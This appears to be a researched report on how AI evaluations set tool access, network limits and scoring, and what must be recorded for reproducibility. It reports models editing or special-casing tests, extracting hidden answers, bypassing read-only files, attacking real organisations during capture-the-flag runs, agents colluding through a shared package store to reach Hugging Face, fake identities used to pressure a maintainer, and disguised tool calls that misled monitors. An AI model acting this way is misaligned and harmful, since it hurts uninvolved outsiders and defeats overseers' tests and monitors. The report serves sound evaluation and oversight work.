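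When the models couldn't see the tests, cheating fell almost to zero, but they also did worse on the ordinary, solvable versions of the tasks. The near-zero rate is poor evidence of honesty, since a model can't deliberately match a wrong answer it hasn't seen. Making the tests visible but read-only restored performance on the solvable tasks and prevented the models from editing the tests. This worked well against Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated mainly by editing, but models could still write code that special-cased the tests.

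Letting the models end a task by asking for a person to step in also reduced cheating. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Opus 4.1's changed much less. Allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average cheating rate across models from 33% to 38%.

Models can cheat without tools. In one set of puzzles, the models received the tests in the prompt and could only submit code as text. GPT-5's cheating rate ranged from 1% to 92%, depending on the prompt's wording. The higher rates partly reflect ambiguous instructions, because the loosest prompt told the model both to follow the specification and to pass every test.

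Current models may behave differently from these 2025 ones. In *The Troy Moment*, GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes edited the tests after receiving a forged permission, but Claude Fable 5.1 never did. Making files read-only may not be enough to stop current models, since the ones in Lim and Neo's audits usually bypassed the restriction unless a project rule forbade it.

### What each condition can show

In the table below, "observable" means a suitable test can detect the behaviour, "impossible" means the model lacks the means to do it, and "masked" means the tools or the grading can hide it from the final score. Entries that name no study are inferences from what the condition provides, not measured results.

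| Behaviour | Minimal | Typical | Maximal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insecure function | Observable. In von Arx and colleagues' single-reply runs, 5% to 24% of applications worked but were exploitable. | Observable with hidden security tests. Wu and colleagues found working but vulnerable code on most tasks. | Masked if the scanner that guides the model also grades it, as Lunghi and colleagues found. Otherwise observable. |
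| Invented package | Observable. Churilov found 3.6% to 5.0% of package mentions. | Masked if the model corrects the name after a failed installation. The log still shows it. | Masked in the same way. *Names Can Hurt* suggests that a lookup would also accept many bad names. |
| Altered test | Impossible, though a model that sees the tests can write code to fool them. | Observable. Zhong and colleagues found that Claude models cheated mainly in this way. | Observable, but masked as skill if the altered tests decide which attempt counts. |
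| Destructive command | Impossible. The model can only recommend one. | Observable if the sandbox contains something to lose. Zhong and colleagues cite a user whose assistant deleted a test file. | Observable, with wider permissions allowing more damage. |
| False report of testing | Observable, because any claim to have run the code is false. | Observable if the evaluator checks the report against the log. | Observable in the same way, but easier to miss in a very long log. |

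False reports are the only harmful act that a minimal evaluation can detect more easily than a typical or maximal one. But a text-only evaluation can't show how often a model that can run the code's tests skips them and says they passed.

A minimal test is useful for finding out what code a model writes unaided, or which packages it invents, but it is a poor guide to choosing a coding agent. In von Arx and colleagues' study, Sonnet 4.5 wrote more applications that were both secure and working than GPT-5 did in a single reply, but fewer when each model worked in its own company's harness. A company choosing an agent should test it with its usual tools on projects like its own, including the insecure code they already contain, and grade the results with hidden security tests.

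To find out whether a model will tamper with tests or destroy files, an evaluator has to provide writable tests and files that matter to the task, and record every attempt. Typical tools are enough for this if they match real use. Maximal tools are better for finding out how secure a model's code can be when someone asks for security and provides every available check.

A single tool condition can't show both whether a model would act harmfully and what code it would write without tools. Removing tools makes most harmful acts impossible, while restoring them lets the model correct or disguise the code it would otherwise have written. An evaluator could save the model's first draft before it runs anything, but a model that expects to test its code may write a rougher draft than one with a single chance.

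Testing CeSIA's suggestion therefore requires two runs of the same tasks. In both, the model would receive the same prompt and could read and edit the project, but in one the sandbox would block all code execution. The evaluator would grade the finished code with hidden security tests. Detecting a fall in the share of working but vulnerable programs from 65% to 55% would take about 370 independent tasks per condition. Wu and colleagues' benchmark has 450 tasks, but they come in groups of three built on the same vulnerability, so they aren't fully independent and an evaluator might need more.

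## Do the limits set for a test hold?

An experiment that compares a model with and without code execution works only if the model in the second condition can't run code. Suppose the evaluator removes the shell but leaves a file editor, and the project's software runs its tests after every save. The model can then run code by saving it. The evaluator will wrongly report that the model had no code execution, and can't detect the mistake from the score.

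### Four kinds of limit

An evaluator who doesn't want a model to look up the fix for the leap-day bug can leave web search out of its tools, tell it not to go online, have the system refuse its requests, or cut its machine off from the internet.

Removing a tool only stops the model from calling that tool. A model without a browsing tool can still fetch a web page with an ordinary command if it has a shell on a machine with internet access. Removing a tool is a reliable limit only if no remaining tool can do the same job.

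Many models will follow an instruction that sets a limit, but the instruction doesn't prevent a model from breaking it. A statement such as "you have no internet access" is weaker than an instruction because it doesn't forbid anything. If the statement is false, a model that finds a connection has to work out whether using it is allowed.

When permissions enforce a limit, software checks each request and rejects the forbidden ones, whatever the model tries to do. This works as long as the check covers every route to a forbidden action and the model can't change the rules or obtain someone else's credentials. The read-only files in Lim and Neo's audits were a weak limit of this kind, since the models usually got round the protection with the tools they already had.

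Isolation stops a model's machine from reaching outside servers, so the model can't log in to them even with a stolen password. But complete isolation is inconvenient because coding tasks often need packages from outside, and every service that the evaluator allows gives the model a possible way out.

### Answers left within reach

Most breaches of a test's limits are mundane. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes most reward hacks as simple shortcuts, such as finding an answer on a public website or in a project's version history.

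These leaks are hard to avoid when a benchmark uses real bugs, because the projects have published their fixes. An evaluator may restore the date library to its state on the day before its leap-day fix, but the copy may still contain the later commit history, including the fix. Blocking the web doesn't solve the problem if the model can install packages, because the newest release contains the fix.

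In *UserSWE*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested 11 coding agents on 72 bug-fixing tasks in which a simulated user replies after each attempt. They kept the original fix and the hidden tests outside the agent's workspace. The agents could read general documentation but not retrieve the task's own bug report, later versions of the code or ready-made fixes, whether from code-hosting sites, package registries or cached copies. The software recorded every outside lookup.

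After each batch of runs, an audit agent checks the transcripts against a 13-item rubric. The rubric covers, among other things, whether the tested agent received hidden tests, took a later fix from the local history, found and used a task-specific answer online, or made up test results. Wu and colleagues distrust a score only when the flagged behaviour changed the verdict. If the software blocked a lookup, for example, the agent gained nothing from it. The researchers also read transcripts after each batch and add rules for new kinds of failure, which takes one person about a day. The rubric can therefore miss a form of cheating until someone notices it.

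With only 72 tasks, one leaked fix can change the ranking. After eight turns, GPT-6 Astra had solved 59 tasks, while Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 had solved 58 each. On a large benchmark such as Humanity's Last Exam, a few leaks matter much less.

Leaks can also make models look more alike. Let s be the share of tasks that a model solves honestly, and λ the share of the remaining tasks on which it finds and uses a leaked answer. Its observed score is then

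s + (1 − s)λ.

If λ is 20%, a model with an honest score of 50% appears to score 60%, and one with an honest score of 80% appears to score 84%. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 24. But if the stronger model is also better at finding leaks, the gap may grow.

### One model, three time horizons

When a model cheats often, its result can depend more on how evaluators score the cheating than on how well it performs in the honest runs. In June, METR (2026) tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at a 50% success rate (AISI uses 80%). In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. It also used intermediate submissions to learn about a hidden test suite.

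| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none reported here |

The figures for discarded runs come from R&D World, which also reports that METR did not regard any of the three as a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities.

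Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR normally counts cheating as failure. Under that rule, Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Counting the attempts that involved cheating as successes multiplies Sol's estimate by about 24.

Suppose a model solves four of ten tasks honestly, fails two honestly and cheats on the other four. Its score is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success and 67% if the evaluator discards the four tasks. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved any of the four honestly, and counting it as success assumes that it could have solved them all. If the evaluator caught every case of cheating, the score the model would have earned honestly must lie between 40% and 80%. Discarding the four tasks may inflate the score, because a model is more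 likely to cheat on tasks it finds hard, and the remaining tasks may therefore be unusually easy.

METR's range is much wider than the one in this example because a time horizon depends heavily on the longest tasks. METR's tasks take people from a few minutes to a day, so 270 hours is far beyond what the suite can measure. Discarding the cheating runs removed the data for several of the long tasks, which helps explain the very wide confidence interval.

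Strict scoring best supports a claim about what Sol demonstrably did within the rules. But it gives a poor upper limit on what Sol could do, because when a model takes a shortcut, the run doesn't show whether it could have succeeded without one. METR also believes that the harness's prompts and the tasks' exact wording can affect how often a model cheats, so different wording might have produced a different estimate even under the same scoring rule.

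### A connection that neither company knew about

Anthropic disclosed a more serious failure in July 2026. Its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during simulations it believed were closed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden data. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, which ran the test environment, meant that the machines were online without either company knowing.

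Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and, in four runs, attacked a real company with the same name instead, gaining access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. An internal research model broke into a company's application but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

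The models were meant to reach only a simulated network, but they had access to the whole internet. Anthropic told them in the prompt that there was no connection, but did not tell them to stay off the internet or specify which systems were off limits. Anthropic thinks a clear statement of scope would probably have kept Claude from going online.

Later experiments support this for some of the models. In a second assessment, Anthropic (2026) changed the evidence the models saw and restarted them from various points in the transcripts. When clues showed that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 continued much less often. Mythos 5 kept attacking even when the signs of a real network were stronger, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model usually continued too, so its decision to stop in the original run may have been due to chance.

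Anthropic first explained the attacks by saying the models believed they were in a simulation. It now says it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs, and it describes their reasoning as biased towards conclusions that let them continue. It is hard to settle which explanation is right because Anthropic's false prompt had given the models a reason to think that everything they met was simulated. Their mistakes are therefore weaker evidence of bad intentions than the same acts would be after an accurate prompt. But the false prompt doesn't excuse Opus 4.7, which recognised that the company was real and attacked it anyway.

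### A shared package store

In OpenAI's case, the models broke through limits that were in place. The company was testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model has to exploit a given software flaw. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and unable to communicate with one another. According to its technical report (OpenAI, 2026), the agents ran in separate containers and fetched software packages from an internal store so they would not need to contact public registries.

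But the agents all shared one store, which had its own internet connection for downloading packages. They found ways to leave messages for one another in the store, then used previously unknown flaws to reach the internet through it. The seemingly minor permission to install packages greatly expanded what the agents could do.

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Together, the agents achieved things that none could have achieved alone. OpenAI had set out to measure what a single isolated agent could do, but a success in these runs would not have shown that.

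ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. If an evaluator accidentally includes an impossible task, it measures how a model responds to failure instead of the skill it was meant to test.

The agents also misunderstood the scoring. They knew how to produce the secret data that proved success, but they thought the scorer would check how they had obtained it. METR believes that OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so false solutions would have passed. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI places more emphasis on the agents' attempts to look up solutions.

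OpenAI had warning signs well before the attack. In late May, an internal team saw an agent use the message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the store to communicate, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. After an outage in early July, OpenAI closed some of the gaps and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, but the agents had a new message board a day later.

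### Open by design

The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models attacked simulated networks. The institute (AISI) had switched on internet access so that the models could download tools, and had arranged for the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous requests, to be switched off. It did not tell the models to avoid real people or outside systems, because that instruction had seemed unnecessary for models with safety training.

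In ten runs, models took a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the test. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no evidence of resulting harm, and no model tried to break out of its sandbox.

The network was therefore as open as AISI had intended, but AISI had misjudged how the models would use it. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the model to treat the task as impossible within the intended scope. That can't be the whole explanation, because models also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) also reports ambiguities in how each side had expected the internet-enabled tests to run.

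Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The runs were not independent, which weakens this evidence of a difference between the models. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing accounts and files it had created, and later agents found and used them. On a live network, one run can change what later runs have available, even if the evaluator's settings stay the same.

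### Checking the conditions

Before the run, the evaluator's simplest check is to try to reach the internet, other agents' machines and the scoring software from inside the sandbox, through every service the model can use. The evaluator should also confirm that fictional companies don't share names with real websites and that someone can solve the task in the intended way. A basic connection test would probably have exposed the mistake in Anthropic's evaluations. It would not have been enough for OpenAI, which had tested its sandbox but did not know about the flaws its agents found.

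During the run, software outside the model's control needs to record tool calls and network traffic, and someone has to be able to stop the run. AISI's general security monitoring raised an alert on 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned actions began. AISI is now adding monitoring that can flag or block such actions as they happen.

Some monitors also read the model's reasoning. OpenAI says its current monitor of this kind would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But reasoning can mislead a monitor. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model kept writing that it was in a simulation. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. However, the monitor would probably have missed the research model's attack if that model had not described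 the harm in its reasoning. It therefore makes sense to run a monitor both with and without the reasoning.

The transcripts that evaluators read after a run may not be entirely reliable. In about 7% of the OpenAI transcripts that METR evaluated, agents made some tool calls look like different ones, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. Evaluators can compare the transcript with a separate record of network traffic.

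Reading a random sample is unlikely to uncover rare failures. Anthropic's first review found six affected runs among 141,006. A random sample of 1,000 transcripts would have had only about a 4% chance of including any of them:

1 − (1 − 1,000/141,006)⁶ ≈ 0.04.

Anthropic's automated search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. In August, the company found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in those transcripts. It then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet use and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. Anthropic found the same four incidents, which spanned seven runs in all, and no others of similar severity.

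Evaluators then have to decide how to treat the affected scores. If a connection was open but the model never used it, the result may still be valid, as long as the logs are detailed enough to show this. If the model used the connection to get an answer, the run should not count as a success, but it is still useful evidence of what the model is inclined to do. The best remedy is to close the gap and run the task again. If that is too expensive, the evaluator can publish two scores, one counting cheating as success and the other counting it as failure, as METR did. Ideally, the evaluator chooses the main scoring rule before seeing the results.

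Outside investigators can help, since a company has reasons to prefer the mildest explanation of an incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, because experts often can't tell from a transcript alone why a model acted as it did.

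### How open should a test be?

The argument for generous access is that real attackers have the internet, where they can download new tools, read about recently discovered flaws and look for people to deceive. AISI opened its network to reproduce what a capable human attacker could do. If the network had been sealed, AISI would not have seen Mythos 5 try to manipulate a real maintainer.

A simulation can't fully replace that evidence. Anthropic later rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation, and Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. But the two newer models did so only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, which makes it difficult to tell how they would behave on a real network.

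The people whose systems a model attacks have not agreed to take part in the test. Evaluators test new models because they don't know what the models can do, so they can't rely on a model being too weak or too well behaved to cause harm. AISI acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance stopped the agent from succeeding. Vigilance may not be enough to stop a more capable model.

Leaving the safeguards on would reduce the danger, but it can also ruin the measurement. Anthropic's cyber classifiers would have blocked its three main incidents, but the exercise instructions would have triggered them before the model had done anything wrong. Similarly, OpenAI found that its production harness and system prompt could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, but this is reassuring only about ordinary use.

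Evaluators can avoid part of this conflict by working out what models need the connection for. AISI's models needed the internet to download tools, which doesn't require access to real software developers' accounts. A local collection of packages would serve the same purpose. OpenAI's was poorly designed because many agents shared a store that was itself online. Giving each run its own offline copy would remove both the shared message board and that route to the internet, but it would cost more, and a needed tool might be missing.

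This solution doesn't work when the test is about live websites or real people, which evaluators can only simulate with less realism. AISI's new approach to such tests is sensible. AISI will require a specific justification for internet access, limit which parts of the network a model can reach and watch the run as it happens. If an evaluator can't contain a test well enough to protect outsiders, it is better to run the less realistic version and accept that it may underestimate the model.

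## What must be recorded for a result to be repeated

An evaluator reports that a model repaired the leap-day bug in 13 of 20 attempts, but a second team runs the test and gets 8 of 20. The company may have updated the model, the second team may have used a different harness, or a limit may have failed in one of the two tests. Chance alone would also produce a gap this large about a fifth of the time. To choose between these explanations, both teams need a record of what the model had access to in each test.

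### Rerun, reproduction and replication

In a rerun, the evaluator repeats its own test with everything unchanged. In a reproduction, another team rebuilds the test from the published description. In a replication, someone deliberately changes the conditions, perhaps with another harness or a new set of date bugs, to see whether the result still holds. Researchers don't use these words consistently. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* defines reproducibility as the ability to obtain "consistent model evaluation results" with the same data, code and conditions, which covers reruns and reproductions. Replication is more a test of external validity.

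An exact rerun is impossible once the model or any part of the test environment has changed. Companies retire old versions of their models, and sometimes change a model without changing its name. AISI got different results from two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview, so recording only the model's name wouldn't show which checkpoint produced which result. Coding agents, package registries and websites also change. An evaluator can save a copy of the harness and the packages, but can't recover last month's search results unless the harness stored every page the model read.

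A reproduction can fail even if nothing has changed, because the second team may not know what the first one did. The prompt may be secret, or the evaluator may have altered a public benchmark. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's report on o3. OpenAI had turned a multiple-choice test about laboratory protocols into open-ended questions to make it harder and more realistic. The change may well have improved the test, but a team that downloaded the original would be running a different one.

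If a second team repeats an evaluation with its own harness and gets a different score, say 8 of 20, the first result may have been wrong, or it may have been right only for the first harness. The second team can find out which by first reproducing the original conditions and then changing one thing at a time.

Some questions don't require running the model again. Xuan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science*, describe an evaluation as a procedure E that turns evidence X into judgments Y:

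E: X → Y.

For a model that acts through tools, the record of a run includes the model's actions, tool calls and costs, along with the changes it made to its environment. If the evaluator keeps all of this, other people can score the run differently later, even after the company has retired the model. METR's three very different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol came from three ways of scoring the same runs. If METR had kept only pass or fail for each run, nobody could have calculated the other two.

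### How close a rerun should come

Suppose a model makes one independent attempt at each of n tasks and succeeds on task i with probability pᵢ. The standard deviation of its score from one rerun to the next is

√[Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)] ÷ n.

If a model has a 60% chance of solving each of 50 tasks, the standard deviation of its score is about 7 percentage points, so two runs could easily differ by 10. But a model that always solves the same 30 tasks and never solves the other 20 also scores 60%. Its score shouldn't vary at all, so a drop of even one task means something has changed.

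The total score can't distinguish these two models, so an evaluator has to run each task several times and record the results task by task. Princeton University's comment on the NIST draft recommends this and describes a study of 14 models with five runs per task. According to the comment, this matters in practice because a developer can work on a fixed set of failures, whereas failures that change from run to run are much harder to plan for.

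A confidence interval often describes how a model would do on similar questions it hasn't seen, rather than how much its score would vary if the same test were rerun. For example, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from the Canadian government, gives a 95% interval of 74% to 89% for a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right. A rerun on the same 100 questions may land much closer to 83, so a result of 76 could mean the test has changed even though it lies inside the interval.

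### What the documents ask for

Several documents now list what evaluators should record. NIST announced the draft of NIST AI 800-2 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. NIST does not appear to have published a final version, and the international network's July document still cites the draft. According to Princeton University, the draft recommends that evaluators document their protocol settings and consider reporting results for individual test items. It lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

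The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to record "the model version, provider, code commit hash, and all relevant protocol settings". A commit hash identifies an exact version of the code. Evaluators should also keep full logs and label each one as a debugging, development or final run, so that no one later mistakes a practice run for a result.

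The example protocol from METR (2024) gives more guidance on running a test than on describing it. The model's computing budget should be "at least 2x the cost of human labor" for the task, so if a person would take four hours at $100 an hour, the model should get at least $800 worth of computing. If the confidence interval includes a danger threshold, the evaluator either reruns all the tasks until the interval falls below it, with a correction for stopping early, or treats the model as dangerous. The correction depends on how many rounds the evaluator ran, so the record has to include them all.

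STREAM is a checklist for reports on chemical and biological tests, but McCaslin and colleagues say that much of it also applies to other fields. It requires the "exact model version(s) tested", the safeguards active during the test, the elicitation techniques and the number of runs. Under STREAM, reports should also include results under alternative conditions, which would include a comparison with and without tools. Outsiders can use the checklist to grade reports, as *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) did with three companies' model reports from spring 2025.

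The table compares the network's document, the definitions in the EU Code, METR's main protocol and STREAM's summary checklist.

| Document | Tools and harness | Budget | Network access | Safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| International network | Code version, prompt templates, logs of interactions | Reasoning effort, number of trials | Disable the internet unless essential | State whether on or off, and why |
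| EU Code | Evaluation code, environment, elicitation techniques | Covered by elicitation techniques | Covered by the description of the environment | Suggests reruns with different strengths |
| METR's protocol | Tune the scaffold on separate practice tasks | At least twice the human labour cost | No separate rule | No separate rule |
| STREAM | Elicitation techniques | Number of runs | No separate item | State which were active |

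None of the four documents separately requires network rules to be recorded, although open or badly closed networks led to the most serious incidents of 2026. One reason is that several of them mainly address question-and-answer tests, in which the model has no network to use. NIST's advice on cheating by AI agents suggests standardising the affordances and restrictions for each benchmark, which would help most where the four documents' lists are vaguest.

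All of these documents are voluntary, but a company that declines to sign the EU Code must still show in some other way that it meets the requirements of the EU AI Act. Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* describes the Code as a voluntary framework under Article 56 of the Act. According to the institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission can enforce the Act's requirements from 2 August 2026, for example by demanding information or access to a model.

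Appendix 3 of the Code's safety chapter requires signatories' evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must also use state-of-the-art elicitation that matches both likely attackers and expected use. Examples include tools, scaffolding and computing budget. A company could therefore breach its commitments by testing with too few tools, even if it described the test perfectly.

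### What evaluators disclose in practice

Anthropic discloses the tools, the token limit and the precautions against leaked answers it used when testing Claude Mythos Preview on Humanity's Last Exam, so a reader can tell what kind of help the model had. To reproduce the score, another team would also need the list of blocked sites, the exact prompts and the pages the model found. DeepSeek doesn't describe the tools its model used, so nobody could even start to reproduce its score.

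AISI independently tested the same model on The Last Ones and reports the network access, token limit, number of attempts and absence of defenders. Readers can use these details to judge how far the result applies to a real company. Repeating the test would also require a copy of the simulated network and the same model checkpoint.

Some disclosures make an evaluator's own scores look worse. NIST reports that its agents had internet access during tests on SWE-bench Verified so they could install packages, which also let them look up newer code. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, some agents found solutions online. A reader who saw only the percentages would not know to treat the affected scores with caution.

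### A specimen record

Here is a record of the invented test from the start of this section, run under a typical condition in which model P works in its vendor's coding agent.

| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Purpose | Estimate how often P repairs the leap-day bug in ordinary use |
| Model version | P, checkpoint of 14 August 2026, through the vendor's own service on 9 and 10 September; high reasoning effort |
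| Harness version | Vendor's coding agent 4.2.1, automatic updates off; system prompt and tool descriptions saved with the logs |
| Tools and permissions | File editor and shell under one user account, which can write to the source folder and a temporary folder; no administrator rights |
| Files visible | Bug report and whole project as of the day before the real fix, without later history; visible tests are read-only |
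| Network rules | Connection to the model's service from outside the sandbox only; inside it, a separate offline copy of 38 packages for each run |
| Hardware | Virtual machine with 4 processor cores, 8 GB of memory and no graphics processor |
| Limits per attempt | 200,000 tokens, including reasoning; 30 minutes |
| Attempts | 20 planned, each from a fresh copy; one submission each, no feedback from the hidden tests |
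| Safeguards | Vendor's standard safeguards on; no refusals |
| Scoring | Success means passing all 12 hidden tests, three of which check security |
| Enforcement checks | From inside the sandbox, staff failed to reach the internet, another run or the scorer, and failed to change the tests; the real fix passed all 12 hidden tests; traffic logs show no outside connections |
| Deviations | Time limit raised from 20 to 30 minutes after two pilot runs, which do not count |
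| Excluded runs | 2 of 22: run 7 (model service failed) and run 15 (disk full before P's first action); runs 21 and 22 replaced them |
| Result | 13 of 20 succeeded (65%; 95% interval 43% to 82%) |

The tools entry also names the account because a rule that applies only to the editor would not stop the model from changing a file through the shell. The hardware entry lets a second team check whether its reproduction could have failed because its machine was smaller.

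Readers can use the list of excluded runs to check how much the exclusions matter. If both excluded runs had counted as failures, P would have succeeded in 13 of 22 runs, or 59%. If both had counted as successes, the figure would be 68%. The choice makes little difference here, but a reader who saw only "13 of 20" couldn't check that. It would also matter if the evaluator had chosen the exclusions after seeing which runs failed, so a good record includes the exclusion rule and the date the evaluator set it, both of which are missing from this specimen.

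### When a system gets new affordances

The record also lets readers tell when a result no longer applies. If the vendor later connects its agent to the live package registry, the new network rule won't match the recorded one. Such a change would call for outside scrutiny under Sharkey and colleagues' recommendation that "decisions that expand the affordances available to AI systems should be subject to auditing".

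Under this proposal, audits would become stricter as either a system's capabilities or its affordances grow. A company would release a new system in stages, first to trusted evaluators and eventually to the public, with an audit before each stage. It would not publish the weights unless an audit had shown that the risks were small enough. Even a change to the standing instructions could require a new audit if it added dangerous knowledge.

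This proposal is attractive because it ties the audit to a decision that somebody makes at a known time. Withholding a permission for another week is much easier than dealing with the consequences of granting it. But it is hard to decide which changes should require an audit. A coding agent may gain new features every month, and a full audit of each one could take longer than a month.

A permission that looks minor can matter a great deal, as package installation did in OpenAI's tests, so an audit should cover more than the major features. A reviewer has to work out what the system could reach through each new permission, including passwords, other agents and outside machines.

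A quick review of every change could do this, with a full audit only for changes that open a new route. The example safety framework in METR (2025), based partly on the EU Code, similarly sets trigger points for lighter and full evaluations during development and deployment. A quick review will still miss some routes. For example, comparing two lists of permissions would not have revealed the software flaws that OpenAI's agents used.

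Customers can also add to a system's affordances without telling its developer, for example by connecting it to a payment system. The developer's audit can cover the decision whether to allow such connections, but only the customer can test the particular combination, and many customers won't have the staff to do it well.

### What outside auditors need

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the EU Code's requirements for external evaluation. A company that has signed the Code must have qualified independent evaluators assess its model, unless the model is comparably safe to one already assessed or the company can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts. The evaluators must receive adequate access, which can include the model's written reasoning, the probabilities behind its choice of words, measurements of its internal activity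 and the version with the fewest safeguards.

For questions about affordances, the version with few safeguards is probably the most useful item on that list, because refusals are less likely to hide what the system can do. But an auditor also needs the company's own harness and permission to change it. Someone reviewing a plan to allow package installation has to run the system with and without package installation enabled, and check network logs as well as transcripts.

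METR designed its protocol for a small team with about a month and a few million dollars. An auditor who gets a week before launch will have to leave out most of it and should list the omissions in the report.

Independence is harder to arrange than access. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* says that an independent evaluator has no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company. A small firm that earned most of its income from one AI company would struggle to meet that standard, even if its work was excellent. The AI companies' own industry body, Frontier Model Forum, is less strict. Its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) supports outside assessments "where appropriate" and says they can add independence and expertise. This wording leaves room for the company to decide when it needs an assessment, whereas Sharkey and colleagues want that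 to depend on the change in affordances.

### Security, trade secrets and cost

Publishing everything about a dangerous-capability test could help the people it is meant to guard against. ISED would keep jailbreak methods and sensitive test data from the public. It would also withhold a large share of ordinary test questions, because companies might otherwise train on them. These concerns justify withholding prompts, exploits and answers, but they are weak reasons to withhold the test conditions, because an attacker gains very little from learning that a sandbox had 8 GB of memory or that it had internet access.

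ISED proposes giving different details to the public, to trusted bodies such as government institutes, and to the system's developer. In a hacking test, the evaluator could publish the tool list, network rules, budget and excluded runs. A government institute could receive the prompts and full transcripts, and the developer would learn exactly how the model got past its safeguards.

McCaslin and colleagues also propose a way for the public to benefit from details that are too sensitive to publish. The company gives them to an independent third party and prints that party's statement in its report. The reviewer needs to state whether they reran the test, checked the logs or only read the description, because "We reviewed the method and found it sound" could describe just a few hours of reading.

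A company that treats its harness as a trade secret can still publish the version number and a cryptographic hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered the software. An auditor who later receives the harness in confidence can use the hash to confirm that it is the one the company used in its tests. The EU Code also accepts the secure release of evaluation code and data to the EU's AI Office as evidence of reproducibility, so a company can allow an outside check without making them public.

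Tiered disclosure leaves the public relying on people it can't question. McCaslin and colleagues recall that Volkswagen manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars, which shows that a company's account of its own test conditions isn't always enough. Tiered disclosure is much safer if the trusted body can repeat some of the tests and is free to publish any disagreement.

Cost is a weaker objection to keeping records than to repeating tests, because the harness already has most of the settings and can write them to a file automatically. It is expensive to run tests repeatedly, read transcripts carefully and store retired models. A company could spend less on retired models by keeping their weights for a fixed period and loading them only when an auditor asks.

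The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science accepts that evaluators with little money will have to set priorities, but does not say which items should come first. The exact model version, harness version, network rules and excluded runs are good candidates, because they take almost no effort to write down during the test and nobody can work them out from the score afterwards.
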